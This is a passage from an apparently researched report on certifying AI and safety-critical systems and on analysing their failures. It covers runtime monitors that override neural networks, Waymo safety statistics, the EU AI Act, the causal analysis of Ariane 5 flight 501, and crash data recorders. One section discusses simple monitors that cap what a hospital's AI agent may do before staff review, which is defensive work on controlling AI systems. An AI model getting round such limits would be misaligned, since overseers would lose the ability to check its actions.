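Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Better methods have since handled larger networks. A more basic obstacle is describing the situations in which a system must behave safely. The inputs to ACAS Xu have a clear physical meaning, so "directly ahead and approaching" translates into ranges of numbers, but no such ranges describe "there is a deer on the runway" in an image of a million pixels.

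When researchers prove something about an image network, it is usually robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular picture will not change the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby object that people really want the answer to be right, and a robust network can still be wrong. They add that the methods that guarantee robustness had not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car.

### A simple monitor with the power to override

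Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should trust the learned parts of a system as little as possible. They argue that testing alone cannot support claims of very high reliability, so certifiers need a nearly complete understanding of every part on which safety depends. Nobody has that understanding of a large trained network. In their view, safety should therefore depend on other parts that check what the network does and override it when necessary, and that are simple enough to understand and certify in the usual way.

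If an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays over a certain stretch of sea, a network can fly it without restriction inside that area. A conventional navigation system monitors its position, and if it nears the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over and turns it round. The network's quality still determines whether the flight is useful, but the certifier has to examine only the two conventional systems and the switch that hands over control, because the aircraft's safety depends only on these.

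This works because the monitor has an independent, reliable source for the one fact it needs. A monitor for the runway classifier has no such source. It would have to determine whether the runway was clear, and if a simple device could do that, the aircraft would not need the network. A self-driving car has the same problem with pedestrians. Its monitor can use radar to detect an object ahead and brake, but braking hard is a crude response that does little about a car coming from the side and may cause a collision from behind.

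Bloomfield and Rushby try to make such a monitor tolerable by borrowing an arrangement from nuclear power stations, which have an ordinary control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and an emergency shutdown. In a car, the main network might classify an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. An emergency system that recognised only an unknown obstacle would brake hard at the last moment. A separate network between the two, trained to be cautious, could change lanes earlier. The case for safety depends on the emergency system, and the middle network only has to make emergency braking rare.

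Relying more on the middle network is open to the same objection as using separately written versions of a program, because a scene that confuses one network is likely to be difficult for the other. Sometimes it is better to change the task. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, for example, needs far less perception than one in traffic.

The main objection to this approach is that some tasks have no short definition of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves give the example of a language model asked to rewrite a text. The user may be a non-native speaker or a plagiarist, and the text may be the same in both cases. They conclude that general rules built into a monitor for such tools "cannot provide automated protection nor assurance". They advise suppliers to build in points where each customer can attach checks suited to a particular use, and they say society should prepare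 to recover from failures that get through.

Even so, simple monitors are still useful. One could stop the hospital's agent from changing more than twenty appointments before a member of staff reviews them, or from writing to anyone who is not a patient. A certifier could verify both limits without knowing anything about the language model, and they would hold even if the supplier replaced it. But the monitor could not check whether the agent was right to move a particular patient's scan. That would require interpreting the patient's message, and the obvious tool for that is another language model, which would raise the same problem of assurance. So a certificate can show that there is a limit to the damage an agent can do in one go, but for most open-ended tasks it cannot show that the agent does the task well.

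### How many miles are enough?

A company that cannot explain its system may still hope to show that it works by using it a great deal. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out what this would take for driverless cars. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the $3/t$ bound, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse takes

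$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. The conclusion in 2016 was that developers could not possibly drive their way to a proof of safety before putting cars on sale.

Driverless fleets can now realistically reach the first figure. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, reported 96 million driverless miles by June 2025 and 127 million by September. At that summer's pace of about 2.4 million miles a week, it would pass 275 million around the end of 2026.

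The evidence on injuries is already good, because injuries are much more common than deaths and their rate can be measured over fewer miles. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the fleet's first 56.7 million miles with human driving on similar roads in the same cities. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections in which anyone was hurt. Waymo has an interest in the result, but federal rules require it to report crashes to the public database that the study used.

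By September 2025, two people had died in crashes that involved a Waymo car, although other drivers seem to have caused both. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. If both deaths are counted, the upper bound on the death rate rises from about $3/t$ to $6.3/t$, and the fleet would need about 580 million miles to show that it is no worse than the human average. One could exclude crashes that the Waymo car did not cause, but a fair comparison would then also exclude crashes that human drivers did not cause, which would lower the human rate that the fleet has to match.

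The public may also expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough, because Germany would not accept even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars. They suggest a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

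Miles driven are also evidence only about the software that was in use and the roads it drove on. Fleets update their software often and move into cities with snow, and each change makes past miles weaker evidence of future safety. Philip Koopman gives an example of how hard it is to learn about rare faults this way. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million demands, and another has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million demands, so they look the same at first. After a billion demands, engineers will have met nearly every fault in the first system and can have fixed them. In the second they will have met about 1 per cent, and it will go on failing at almost the same rate even if they fix every fault they find. The complexity of city streets suggests that driving may be closer to the second case.

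Waymo's record is strong evidence for a regulator deciding whether the company may continue to operate in Phoenix, and better evidence than most human drivers could offer. But unlike a certificate in aviation, which justifies the first flight, the record cannot justify the initial driving, so someone had to allow the first million miles on other grounds.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the broadest attempt to make something like certification compulsory for AI. Its strictest requirements, short of outright bans, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it is used in one of the fields the Act lists. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics,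 employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of these fields. A provider can keep a system used in a listed field out of the high-risk class by documenting why the system poses no significant risk.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Before selling a system, they must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets these requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself and declares that the system conforms, without a finding from an authorised body. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved. Products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, which sometimes lets the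 manufacturer rely on official technical standards without an outside assessor.

The routes can overlap, as they do for the hospital triage tool described earlier. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, which on its own would mean self-assessment. But software that helps decide a patient's treatment is usually also a medical device. In that case, the provider has to follow the medical-device procedure, which for most such software involves a notified body.

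None of these duties applies yet. They were to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that the technical standards and the national authorities that have to run the system were late. The late standards bear on the first condition of certifiability. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and an assessor has little to check until a standard defines this for a particular kind of system.

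The amendment also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If a company has sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without any assessment, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It makes sense not to impose new rules on old products, and an unchanged design at least has a track record. But the exemption also gives a supplier a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed, because a redesign to fix it could make the whole Act apply to that product.

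Aviation is largely outside the Act's procedures. Instead, the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which is why EASA is drafting its specifications. The July amendment gave machinery similar treatment. It also added a list of categories in which assessors can seek approval, one of which covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". An organisation may therefore be approved to assess agents before there is an agreed way to assess them.

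### Certifying results instead of designs

Two proposals from 2026 start from the view that examining a system once, before use, is the wrong model for AI. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that auditors who work from documents cannot keep up with agents that change constantly and may exist for only a few minutes. It proposes that AI assurance move from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring, as computer security did when it faced a similar problem. The method links each legal duty to a specific claim, the claim to a control, and the control to evidence that software can collect and mark as pass or fail. If a control fails, everyone can see at once which claim is no longer supported.

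They compared thirteen existing frameworks and found that none was ready for this. Their own framework reached the top level, but on a scale they had devised. Automatic checks can confirm every minute that the hospital's agent asked for approval before changing twenty appointments, but whether the changes were sensible is as hard to check continuously as it was to check once.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, proposes that independent bodies certify outcomes. Existing evaluations mostly measure a model's outputs, such as its score on a benchmark, whereas people care about what happens to patients or job applicants after an organisation starts using it. The paper calls for evidence of benefit as well as of the absence of harm. At present, a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives competitors and potential litigants information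 they can use against it, a risk it can avoid by saying nothing. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73 per cent thought that firms with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. An independent certificate would give them evidence for judging those risks.

Outcome-based certification has the same limits as the mileage argument. Outcomes exist only after people have used the system, so other evidence must justify its first use. The figures will also seldom show the risk of a rare disaster before one happens. Certification of this kind also needs a comparison, since patients may do better after a hospital buys a triage tool only because the hospital hired more nurses that year.

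Certification is most promising where outcomes are frequent, measurable and soon known. Hospitals could introduce the triage tool at different times, in random order, and an independent body could compare how long patients with sepsis waited before and after. The comparison would include the effects of the substituted blood pressures, the night-time rule and the hurried nurse, which a test on complete records would miss. The certificate would cover the tool as installed and used in the hospital, and would lapse if the hospital changed the night-time rule or the integrator changed the code.

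## What counts as the cause of a failure

A comparison between hospitals could show that patients with sepsis wait longer after hospitals introduce the triage tool, but not why one man waited two hours and collapsed. His case requires an a posteriori explanation, which is an account of why a particular failure happened, built after the event from the evidence.

An accurate description of a failure is not enough to identify its cause. The hospital's log might correctly record that the network gave the man a 4 and that the nurse accepted it, without showing which of these facts mattered. A general causal claim is not enough either. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) distinguish such claims, which people draw from many past cases in order to predict, from actual causality, which concerns one past event. Even if missing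 blood pressures generally make the tool underrate patients, this man might have scored 4 even if his had been recorded.

Cause is hard to separate from blame. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) describes an experiment about two gardeners whose employer has told them which fertiliser to use. When the plants died, nearly all the participants named the gardener who had broken the instruction as the cause, not the fertiliser. They picked a gardener more often if he had used the wrong fertiliser on purpose than by accident, although his intentions made no difference to the plants. An investigator who wants to prevent the next failure has to work out what made a difference to the outcome before asking who was at fault.

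### The but-for test

The usual starting point is the but-for test, which the philosopher David Lewis put into its modern form in 1973, crediting David Hume. A is a cause of B if B does not happen in a world without A that is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. To test whether the missing blood pressure reading caused the man's wait, we suppose that somebody had taken it and leave the crowded waiting room and the night-time rule as they were.

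Peter Ladkin and his colleagues at the University of Bielefeld built a method of accident investigation, Why-Because Analysis, around the but-for test. *Root Cause Analysis* (Ladkin, 2012) describes the steps. The analyst lists the facts that might matter, picks the event to explain, finds its immediate causes and checks each with the but-for test, then repeats the process for the causes of those causes. The result is a graph of boxes with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For an airline accident, the graph typically has 30 to 120 boxes.

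The analyst also checks whether the list of causes of B, $A_1, \dots, A_n$, is complete. The analyst imagines that B had not happened and asks whether at least one of these causes would then have been absent. If all of them could have been present without B, the list is incomplete. If there isn't enough evidence to fill a gap, the analyst may use an assumption but must label it as one.

This discipline can turn up causes that investigators have overlooked. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and went over an earth bank. Ladkin and Loer (1998) found in *Analysing Aviation Accidents Using WB-Analysis* that the position of the bank and the surface of the runway were both causes. The official report had mentioned both but listed neither as a cause.

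Many causes are things that did not happen, such as a test that nobody ran. But before any accident, many other things also did not happen, so Ladkin and Loer include an absence only if the procedures in force required the event. Even a strictly causal analysis therefore relies on some view of what people should have done.

The but-for test also counts remote factors as causes. Ladkin imagines seeing smoke near his house, cycling away in a hurry and puncturing a tyre on a nail that he would normally have avoided. He thinks it absurd to call the smoke a cause of the puncture, and uses the example against a standard that defines a cause as whatever "leads to" a failure. But the smoke passes the but-for test too. A Why-Because graph would show it as a cause of the hurry and the inattention, and the reader would have to decide whether it was worth mentioning.

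### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) works backwards from the explosion:

1. The rocket broke up because it had turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air.
2. It turned because the nozzles of its engines had swung as far as they could go.
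3. The nozzles swung because the main computer had treated a diagnostic code as flight data and ordered a large correction.
4. The code came from the active inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's position and movement, which had shut down after a software error.
5. The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, because that had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.
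6. Both units had tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the number was too large.

The number was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and came from a function that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart a countdown after a late hold without realigning the unit, which took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the project reused the software because it had worked well on Ariane 4.

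The table applies the but-for test to some of the facts in the Board's report.

| Fact | If it had been otherwise | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The conversion had no protection against large numbers | The units would have kept running | Yes |
| The alignment function ran after lift-off | No conversion would have failed in flight | Yes |
| The units shut down after any software error | They could have kept sending their best estimates | Yes |
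| The backup had the same software as the active unit | A backup without the error could have taken over | Yes |
| Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4 | The number would have stayed within its limit | Yes |
| Nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight | The test would have exposed the error | Yes, if the project had then fixed it |
| Hydraulic pressure at the main engine's nozzle began to oscillate after 22 seconds | Both units would still have shut down | No |

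The design included a backup unit, so the rocket would be lost only if both units failed. That is very unlikely if failures come from random hardware faults, but the two units were identical and had the same design error. The Board criticised a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures.

Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and deliberately left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer within 80 per cent of its capacity. They reasoned that these three could not get too large. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal velocity on Ariane 5. Nobody had checked it against the new rocket's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

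The evidence for this account is unusually good. Searchers recovered both units from about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna, and investigators read the details of the failure from the units' memories. They also reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual flight path. The Board considered its chain of technical causes established beyond reasonable doubt.

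Even so, experts kept arguing about what kind of failure it was. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer blamed the reuse of software without a precise statement of its limits. Ladkin (1998) classed it as a requirements error, though he thought the programming language was partly to blame. Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, noted that there was still no widespread agreement and argued that it was a failure of systems engineering that had little to do with software. Ladkin's research group, RVS, called this argument compelling in *The Ariane 5 Failure*.

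These writers mostly agreed about what had happened but favoured different causes, which can all pass the but-for test. As Ladkin pointed out, accidents usually have many necessary causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. The test does not rank these causes, so singling one out as *the* cause requires a further reason, for example that it would be the cheapest to remove or the most likely to recur.

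### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. The forest would have burned without the first match, and also without the second, so neither passes the test. This problem is called over-determination. The Warsaw accident was a mild case, since the aircraft hit the bank and caught fire, and either would have damaged it. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* advises recognising such cases and establishing the causes in some other way, which is sensible but leaves a gap in the method.

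In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect before another can. In Lewis's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause.

Something similar could have happened on Ariane 5, where two other variables were also unprotected. Suppose one of them would have overflowed a tenth of a second after the velocity number. The velocity overflow shuts the unit down before that can happen, but without the velocity overflow, the later one would have shut the unit down anyway. The velocity overflow therefore fails the but-for test, even though the unit's memory would show that it stopped the computer.

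### Actual causation in symbols

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause that deals with both problems. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The definition starts from a causal model $M$, which consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. A context $\vec{u}$ supplies the values that come from outside the model.

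For the imagined Ariane failure, let each variable be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

- $H$: the velocity number overflows.
- $N$: the other number is going to be too large.
- $O$: the other number overflows.
- $S$: the unit shuts down.

The context sets $H = 1$ and $N = 1$, and the remaining equations are

$$O = N \wedge \neg H, \qquad S = H \vee O$$

The other number overflows only if it is too large and the velocity number has not already stopped the computer. Either overflow shuts the unit down. In the actual case, $O = 0$ and $S = 1$.

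Under the 2015 definition, $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** $(M, \vec{u}) \models (\vec{X} = \vec{x}) \wedge \varphi$. The cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There are a set of variables $\vec{W}$, whose actual values were $\vec{w}^*$, and an alternative value $\vec{x}'$ such that $(M, \vec{u}) \models [\vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}', \vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w}^*]\,\neg\varphi$. If one changes the cause while holding some other things as they actually were, the outcome does not happen.
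- **AC3.** No smaller part of $\vec{X}$ meets AC1 and AC2. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

If $\vec{W}$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC2 adds to that test by letting one hold some facts fixed. In the example, the other number did not overflow, so one can hold $O$ at 0. Changing $H$ to 0 then gives $S = 0 \vee 0 = 0$, so the velocity overflow counts as a cause. The other number's size is not a cause, because changing $N$ to 0 leaves $H = 1$ and the unit still shuts down.

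For the arsonists, the equation is $F = A \vee B$, where $F$ is the fire and $A$ and $B$ are the matches. Changing one match while the other burns does not prevent the fire, but changing both does. So under Halpern's new definition, the cause is the pair, and each match is part of it. The earlier versions of the definition counted each match as a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under the new definition.

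Critics object to this permission to hold facts fixed. In the example, it requires a world where the computer is still running and the other number is too large but somehow doesn't overflow. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, make a similar complaint about Suzy and Billy. They replace the children with two assassins who fire at the same person at the same moment, each unaware of the other. Which bullet arrives first depends on physics, but the law and most people would hold both assassins responsible. One can reply that only one bullet killed the victim, and that what the other assassin deserves is a separate question.

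Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition of cause is right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), he had already concluded that equations alone were not enough, and added assumptions about what normally happens.

The but-for test's awkward answer is sometimes more useful for preventing accidents. In the imagined Ariane failure, the actual cause was the velocity overflow, but engineers who protected only that conversion would lose the next rocket when the other number overflowed. The Inquiry Board wisely recommended checking the range of every internal variable in the flight software.

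### Degree of responsibility

A voter in a landslide seems less responsible for the result than a voter in a close election. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this intuition into a number. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on A alone. If A is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and if A is not a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins 6–5, the result already depends on each of the six votes, so $k = 0$ and each voter's degree is 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. For a vote of 1001–0, the figure in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) is 1/501.

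The six winning voters in the 6–5 vote have degrees of responsibility that add up to 6, so the degrees are not shares of a total. For an engineer, a fault's degree measures how much other work must be done before repairing that fault makes a difference. If three separate faults are each enough to stop a machine, each has degree 1/3, because the other two must be repaired first.

The measure doesn't distinguish between the causes of the flight 501 failure, because every "yes" in the table has $k = 0$ and so a degree of 1. In the triage case, the score, the substituted blood pressure, the hospital's rule and the nurse's decision also each have a degree of 1 if they all pass the but-for test.

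Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what people knew. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, illustrates it with ten marksmen who shoot at a prisoner, only one of whom has a live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But none of them knows who has the bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they consider possible, and whether they deserve moral blame depends on much else.

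### Sharing one failure among components

Another approach divides a fixed total of responsibility among the parts of a system. It represents the system as a transition system, a map of its possible states and the moves between them. A failure is a path through the map that ends in a forbidden state. Forward responsibility is based on every path the system could take, while backward responsibility is based on one failure that happened and which parts could have averted it.

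Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024), in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, use the example of a railway station where one platform is closed. In a simpler version, Alice controls the first switch and can send a train to the open platform or on to Bob. Bob can send it to the closed platform or on to Charlie, who can send it to either platform. One day Alice sends a train to Bob, who sends it to the closed platform, so it never reaches Charlie.

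To analyse this failure, one picks a group and lets its members choose differently. Anyone outside the group who handled the train must do what they did that day. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) calls this step engraving. The pessimistic version assumes that anyone outside the group who did not handle the train, such as Charlie, would make the worst choice for the group. One then checks whether the group can still guarantee that the train avoids the closed platform. Alice can do this alone. Bob cannot, because Charlie might send the train there, but Bob and Charlie can do it together.

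The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among players in a game, turns these answers into shares. Let $\gamma(C)$ be 1 if group $C$ can guarantee safety and 0 if it cannot. With $n$ actors in a set $\mathcal{A}$, the share of actor $a$ is

$$\sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{A} \setminus \{a\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\gamma(C \cup \{a\}) - \gamma(C)\bigr)$$

Alice, Bob and Charlie can join the group one at a time in six possible orders. In each order, the credit goes to the person whose arrival first makes safety certain. Alice gets the credit in four orders, Bob in one (Charlie, Bob, Alice) and Charlie in one (Bob, Charlie, Alice), so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

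The optimistic version assumes that Charlie would have helped. Bob could then have prevented the failure alone, so he and Alice get 1/2 each and Charlie gets nothing.

These shares use more information than a degree of responsibility based only on the smallest set of changes. Baier and Klatt's team compare a state that could make the difference in a single group of three others with a state that could do so in hundreds of groups of four. The smallest-set method gives the first state more responsibility, whereas the Shapley value gives more to the second. The Shapley value takes more computation, because the number of groups doubles with each added actor. The team's software reduces this work by narrowing down which states matter, and they used it to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

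Charlie never touched the train but gets 1/6 of the responsibility, because the shares measure power to prevent the failure, not fault. In the 2021 account by Baier and colleagues, a stricter kind of backward responsibility also requires that a group knew enough at the time to use its power.

### Leveson's objection

Every cause of the Ariane failure had causes of its own. One could ask why the partners left the trajectory out of the specification, then why they had organised their contracts that way. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that an analyst who follows a chain of events has to choose where to stop. Analysts tend to stop when they run out of information, or when they reach a familiar kind of mistake or something they know how to fix. Calling the stopping point the "root cause" hides the fact that the analyst chose it.

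Leveson argues that describing an accident as a chain of events leaves out conditions that last for years. In a study of several spacecraft accidents that involved software, she found that the details differed but the underlying conditions were very similar. These included complacency about software, unclear authority, poor flow of information and reuse of software without a proper safety analysis.

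Her alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A system has safety constraints, conditions it must never violate. Software, operators, managers and regulators are each supposed to enforce some of them, using instructions and feedback. After an accident, investigators ask which constraints nobody enforced, who or what should have enforced them, and why the people involved thought their actions were sensible at the time.

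On flight 501, one such constraint was that reused software had to suit the new rocket's flight path. The supplier built the inertial unit to a specification that left out this flight path, and the unit's early tests followed the same specification. The people who tested the complete system used a simulated unit, partly because they regarded the real one as fully tested already. Looking for unenforced constraints reveals this gap between teams and leads to remedies such as the Board's call for "clear cut authority and responsibility" among the partners.

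Ladkin accepts part of the objection. He defines a root cause as one with no earlier cause under a stated stopping rule, and wants analysts to give reasons for the rule. Those reasons let others challenge the rule, though they don't make it correct. He also admits that Why-Because Analysis offers limited guidance on remedies, because it does not sort causes into technical, organisational and other kinds. Leveson's method has a stopping problem too, since the analyst still decides whether to examine only the company or also its regulator and the legislature.

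The best reply to Leveson is that her method and Why-Because Analysis serve different purposes. Investigators use Why-Because Analysis to find which facts made a difference to a particular accident, while Leveson asks which controls should prevent accidents like it and why they did not work. A weak control may have made no difference to a given accident. The Board considered the oscillating hydraulic pressure on flight 501 significant and still unexplained, but irrelevant to the loss of the rocket. It was worth investigating, but fixing it would not have saved the flight. Investigators can use Leveson's questions to find facts they might have overlooked, then use the but-for test to see which of them made a difference.

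### A model of what would have happened otherwise

All these methods need a model of what would have happened if something had been different. The but-for test uses an imagined alternative to what happened, Halpern and Pearl's method uses equations, and backward responsibility uses a map of possible moves. Leveson's approach also needs a reason to believe that enforcing a constraint would have helped. As Kacianka and colleagues warn, causal conclusions are always relative to the model, and building one involves judgement. For example, in a model where Bob's switch had rusted in place, he could not have diverted the train, and Alice would bear the whole responsibility.

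Investigators of flight 501 had an unusually good model because they could run the actual software. People are harder to model. One passenger at Warsaw, unconscious in his seat with severe fractures, died from carbon monoxide. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* asks whether he would have lived without the gas. Without it, the fire would have been smaller, so the impact would probably have been gentler, and there might have been no accident at all. This scenario differs so much from what happened that the test gives no answer, and the analysis relies on the pathologist's finding instead.

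A neural network can be easier to test in this way than a person, even if nobody understands its weights. In the triage case, nobody knows the man's true blood pressure, but investigators with the other inputs and the frozen network could try every plausible reading. The substituted value was a but-for cause of the score of 4 if all of those readings produced a more urgent score, and was not if none of them did. Elimelech and colleagues apply a similar idea to simulated crashes of a car with a neural controller.

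It is harder to decide what counts as a cause when a system acts partly by chance. In Why-Because Analysis, A is not a necessary cause of B if B *could* have happened without A. Under that rule, if a language model had even a small chance of taking an action anyway, hardly anything would count as a cause of that action. Investigators would instead have to estimate how much A raised the probability of the action, which they cannot do from a single rerun.

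## The records an investigation needs

To apply the but-for test, investigators need a reliable record of what happened. A usable record covers everything that could have made a difference, and its times are accurate enough to put events in order. Nobody has altered it (integrity), and investigators know who has held it since the failure (custody). They also need access to the data and to any documents or software needed to decode it.

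The triage log would be incomplete without the network's inputs. Inaccurate timestamps could also mislead investigators. Suppose the nurse did measure the patient's blood pressure, at 2:10 by the monitor's clock, and the network scored him at 2:12 by the hospital server's clock. If the monitor's clock was five minutes slow, the network scored him before the reading was taken, even though the reading has the earlier timestamp.

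### Flight recorders and car recorders

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder keeps the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and control positions. On recently built American airliners, it records at least 88 kinds of measurement. The cockpit voice recorder keeps the pilots' conversation and other sounds, from which investigators can work out things like engine speed.

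Until recently, American cockpit voice recorders had to keep only the last two hours of sound, after which they recorded over the oldest. A crash usually cuts the power and so preserves the recording, but after a near miss the aircraft flies on and the recorder overwrites the evidence. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, came down to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft. By the time airline officials learned how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the approach.

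According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), overwritten cockpit recordings affected 14 events between 2003 and 2018 and hampered at least 14 more investigations after that. The rule requires newly built aircraft to have recorders that keep 25 hours of audio. European rules have required the same of large new aircraft since 2021. The longer recorder costs at most about $5,200 more. A separate Act of Congress requires existing airliners to have one by May 2030, the trade publication AIN (2026) reports. After an accident, the recording goes to a National Transportation Safety Board laboratory, so the airline does not control the evidence.

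Cars have a simpler device, the event data recorder. It saves data only if a crash crosses a severity threshold or sets off an airbag. American rules have required it to keep data such as speed, braking and throttle position for the five seconds before a crash, recorded twice a second. A car at 60 miles per hour travels about 13 metres between readings, and the recorder can miss a brief touch on the brake in that time. A study for Congress found that five seconds was often too short to capture what drivers did before crashes at intersections or off the road.

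The new standard requires 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings instead of ten. In May 2026 the US car-safety regulator, NHTSA, delayed it. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), most manufacturers must now phase it in between September 2028 and September 2031. They had asked for time to fit more memory and backup power, because the car holds the readings in temporary memory and loses them if power fails before it saves them.

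### Recording who was driving

Speed and braking data do not show whether a person or a computer was in control. Suppose an automated car drives towards a stationary lorry and the driver grabs the wheel half a second before impact. A recorder that stored only the final state would show a human driving.

A separate recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), is meant to prevent this. Doherty (2021) wrote in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* that its purpose is to establish the cause of any crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver. It stores when the automated system switches on or off, leaves its operational design domain or takes fallback action. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the recorder also stores detailed sensor and motion data around a collision.

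A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A proposed amendment to the draft required camera images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a triggering event, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Car suppliers objected in CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would needlessly raise costs. In the United States, an engineering group asked NHTSA to adopt a similar standard, with digital keys to stop people deleting data through the car's diagnostic port. NHTSA changed only the timetable for the existing recorders and the reports manufacturers must file about that timetable.

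### Toyota's unintended acceleration

Between 2000 and 2010, American drivers sent NHTSA 9,698 complaints about cars that accelerated unexpectedly, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. Toyota had been replacing the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with electronics since the 2002 Camry. NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be responsible.

NASA's engineers had what they called "unrestricted access" to the design and source code. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and tested six cars whose owners had complained, including under strong electromagnetic interference. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) reported no electronic fault that was a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described. Complaints had not risen consistently when Toyota introduced the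 electronic throttle, but they did rise with publicity. The report added that the lack of proof of an electronic cause "does not mean it could not occur". The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, was less careful. According to IEEE Spectrum, he announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

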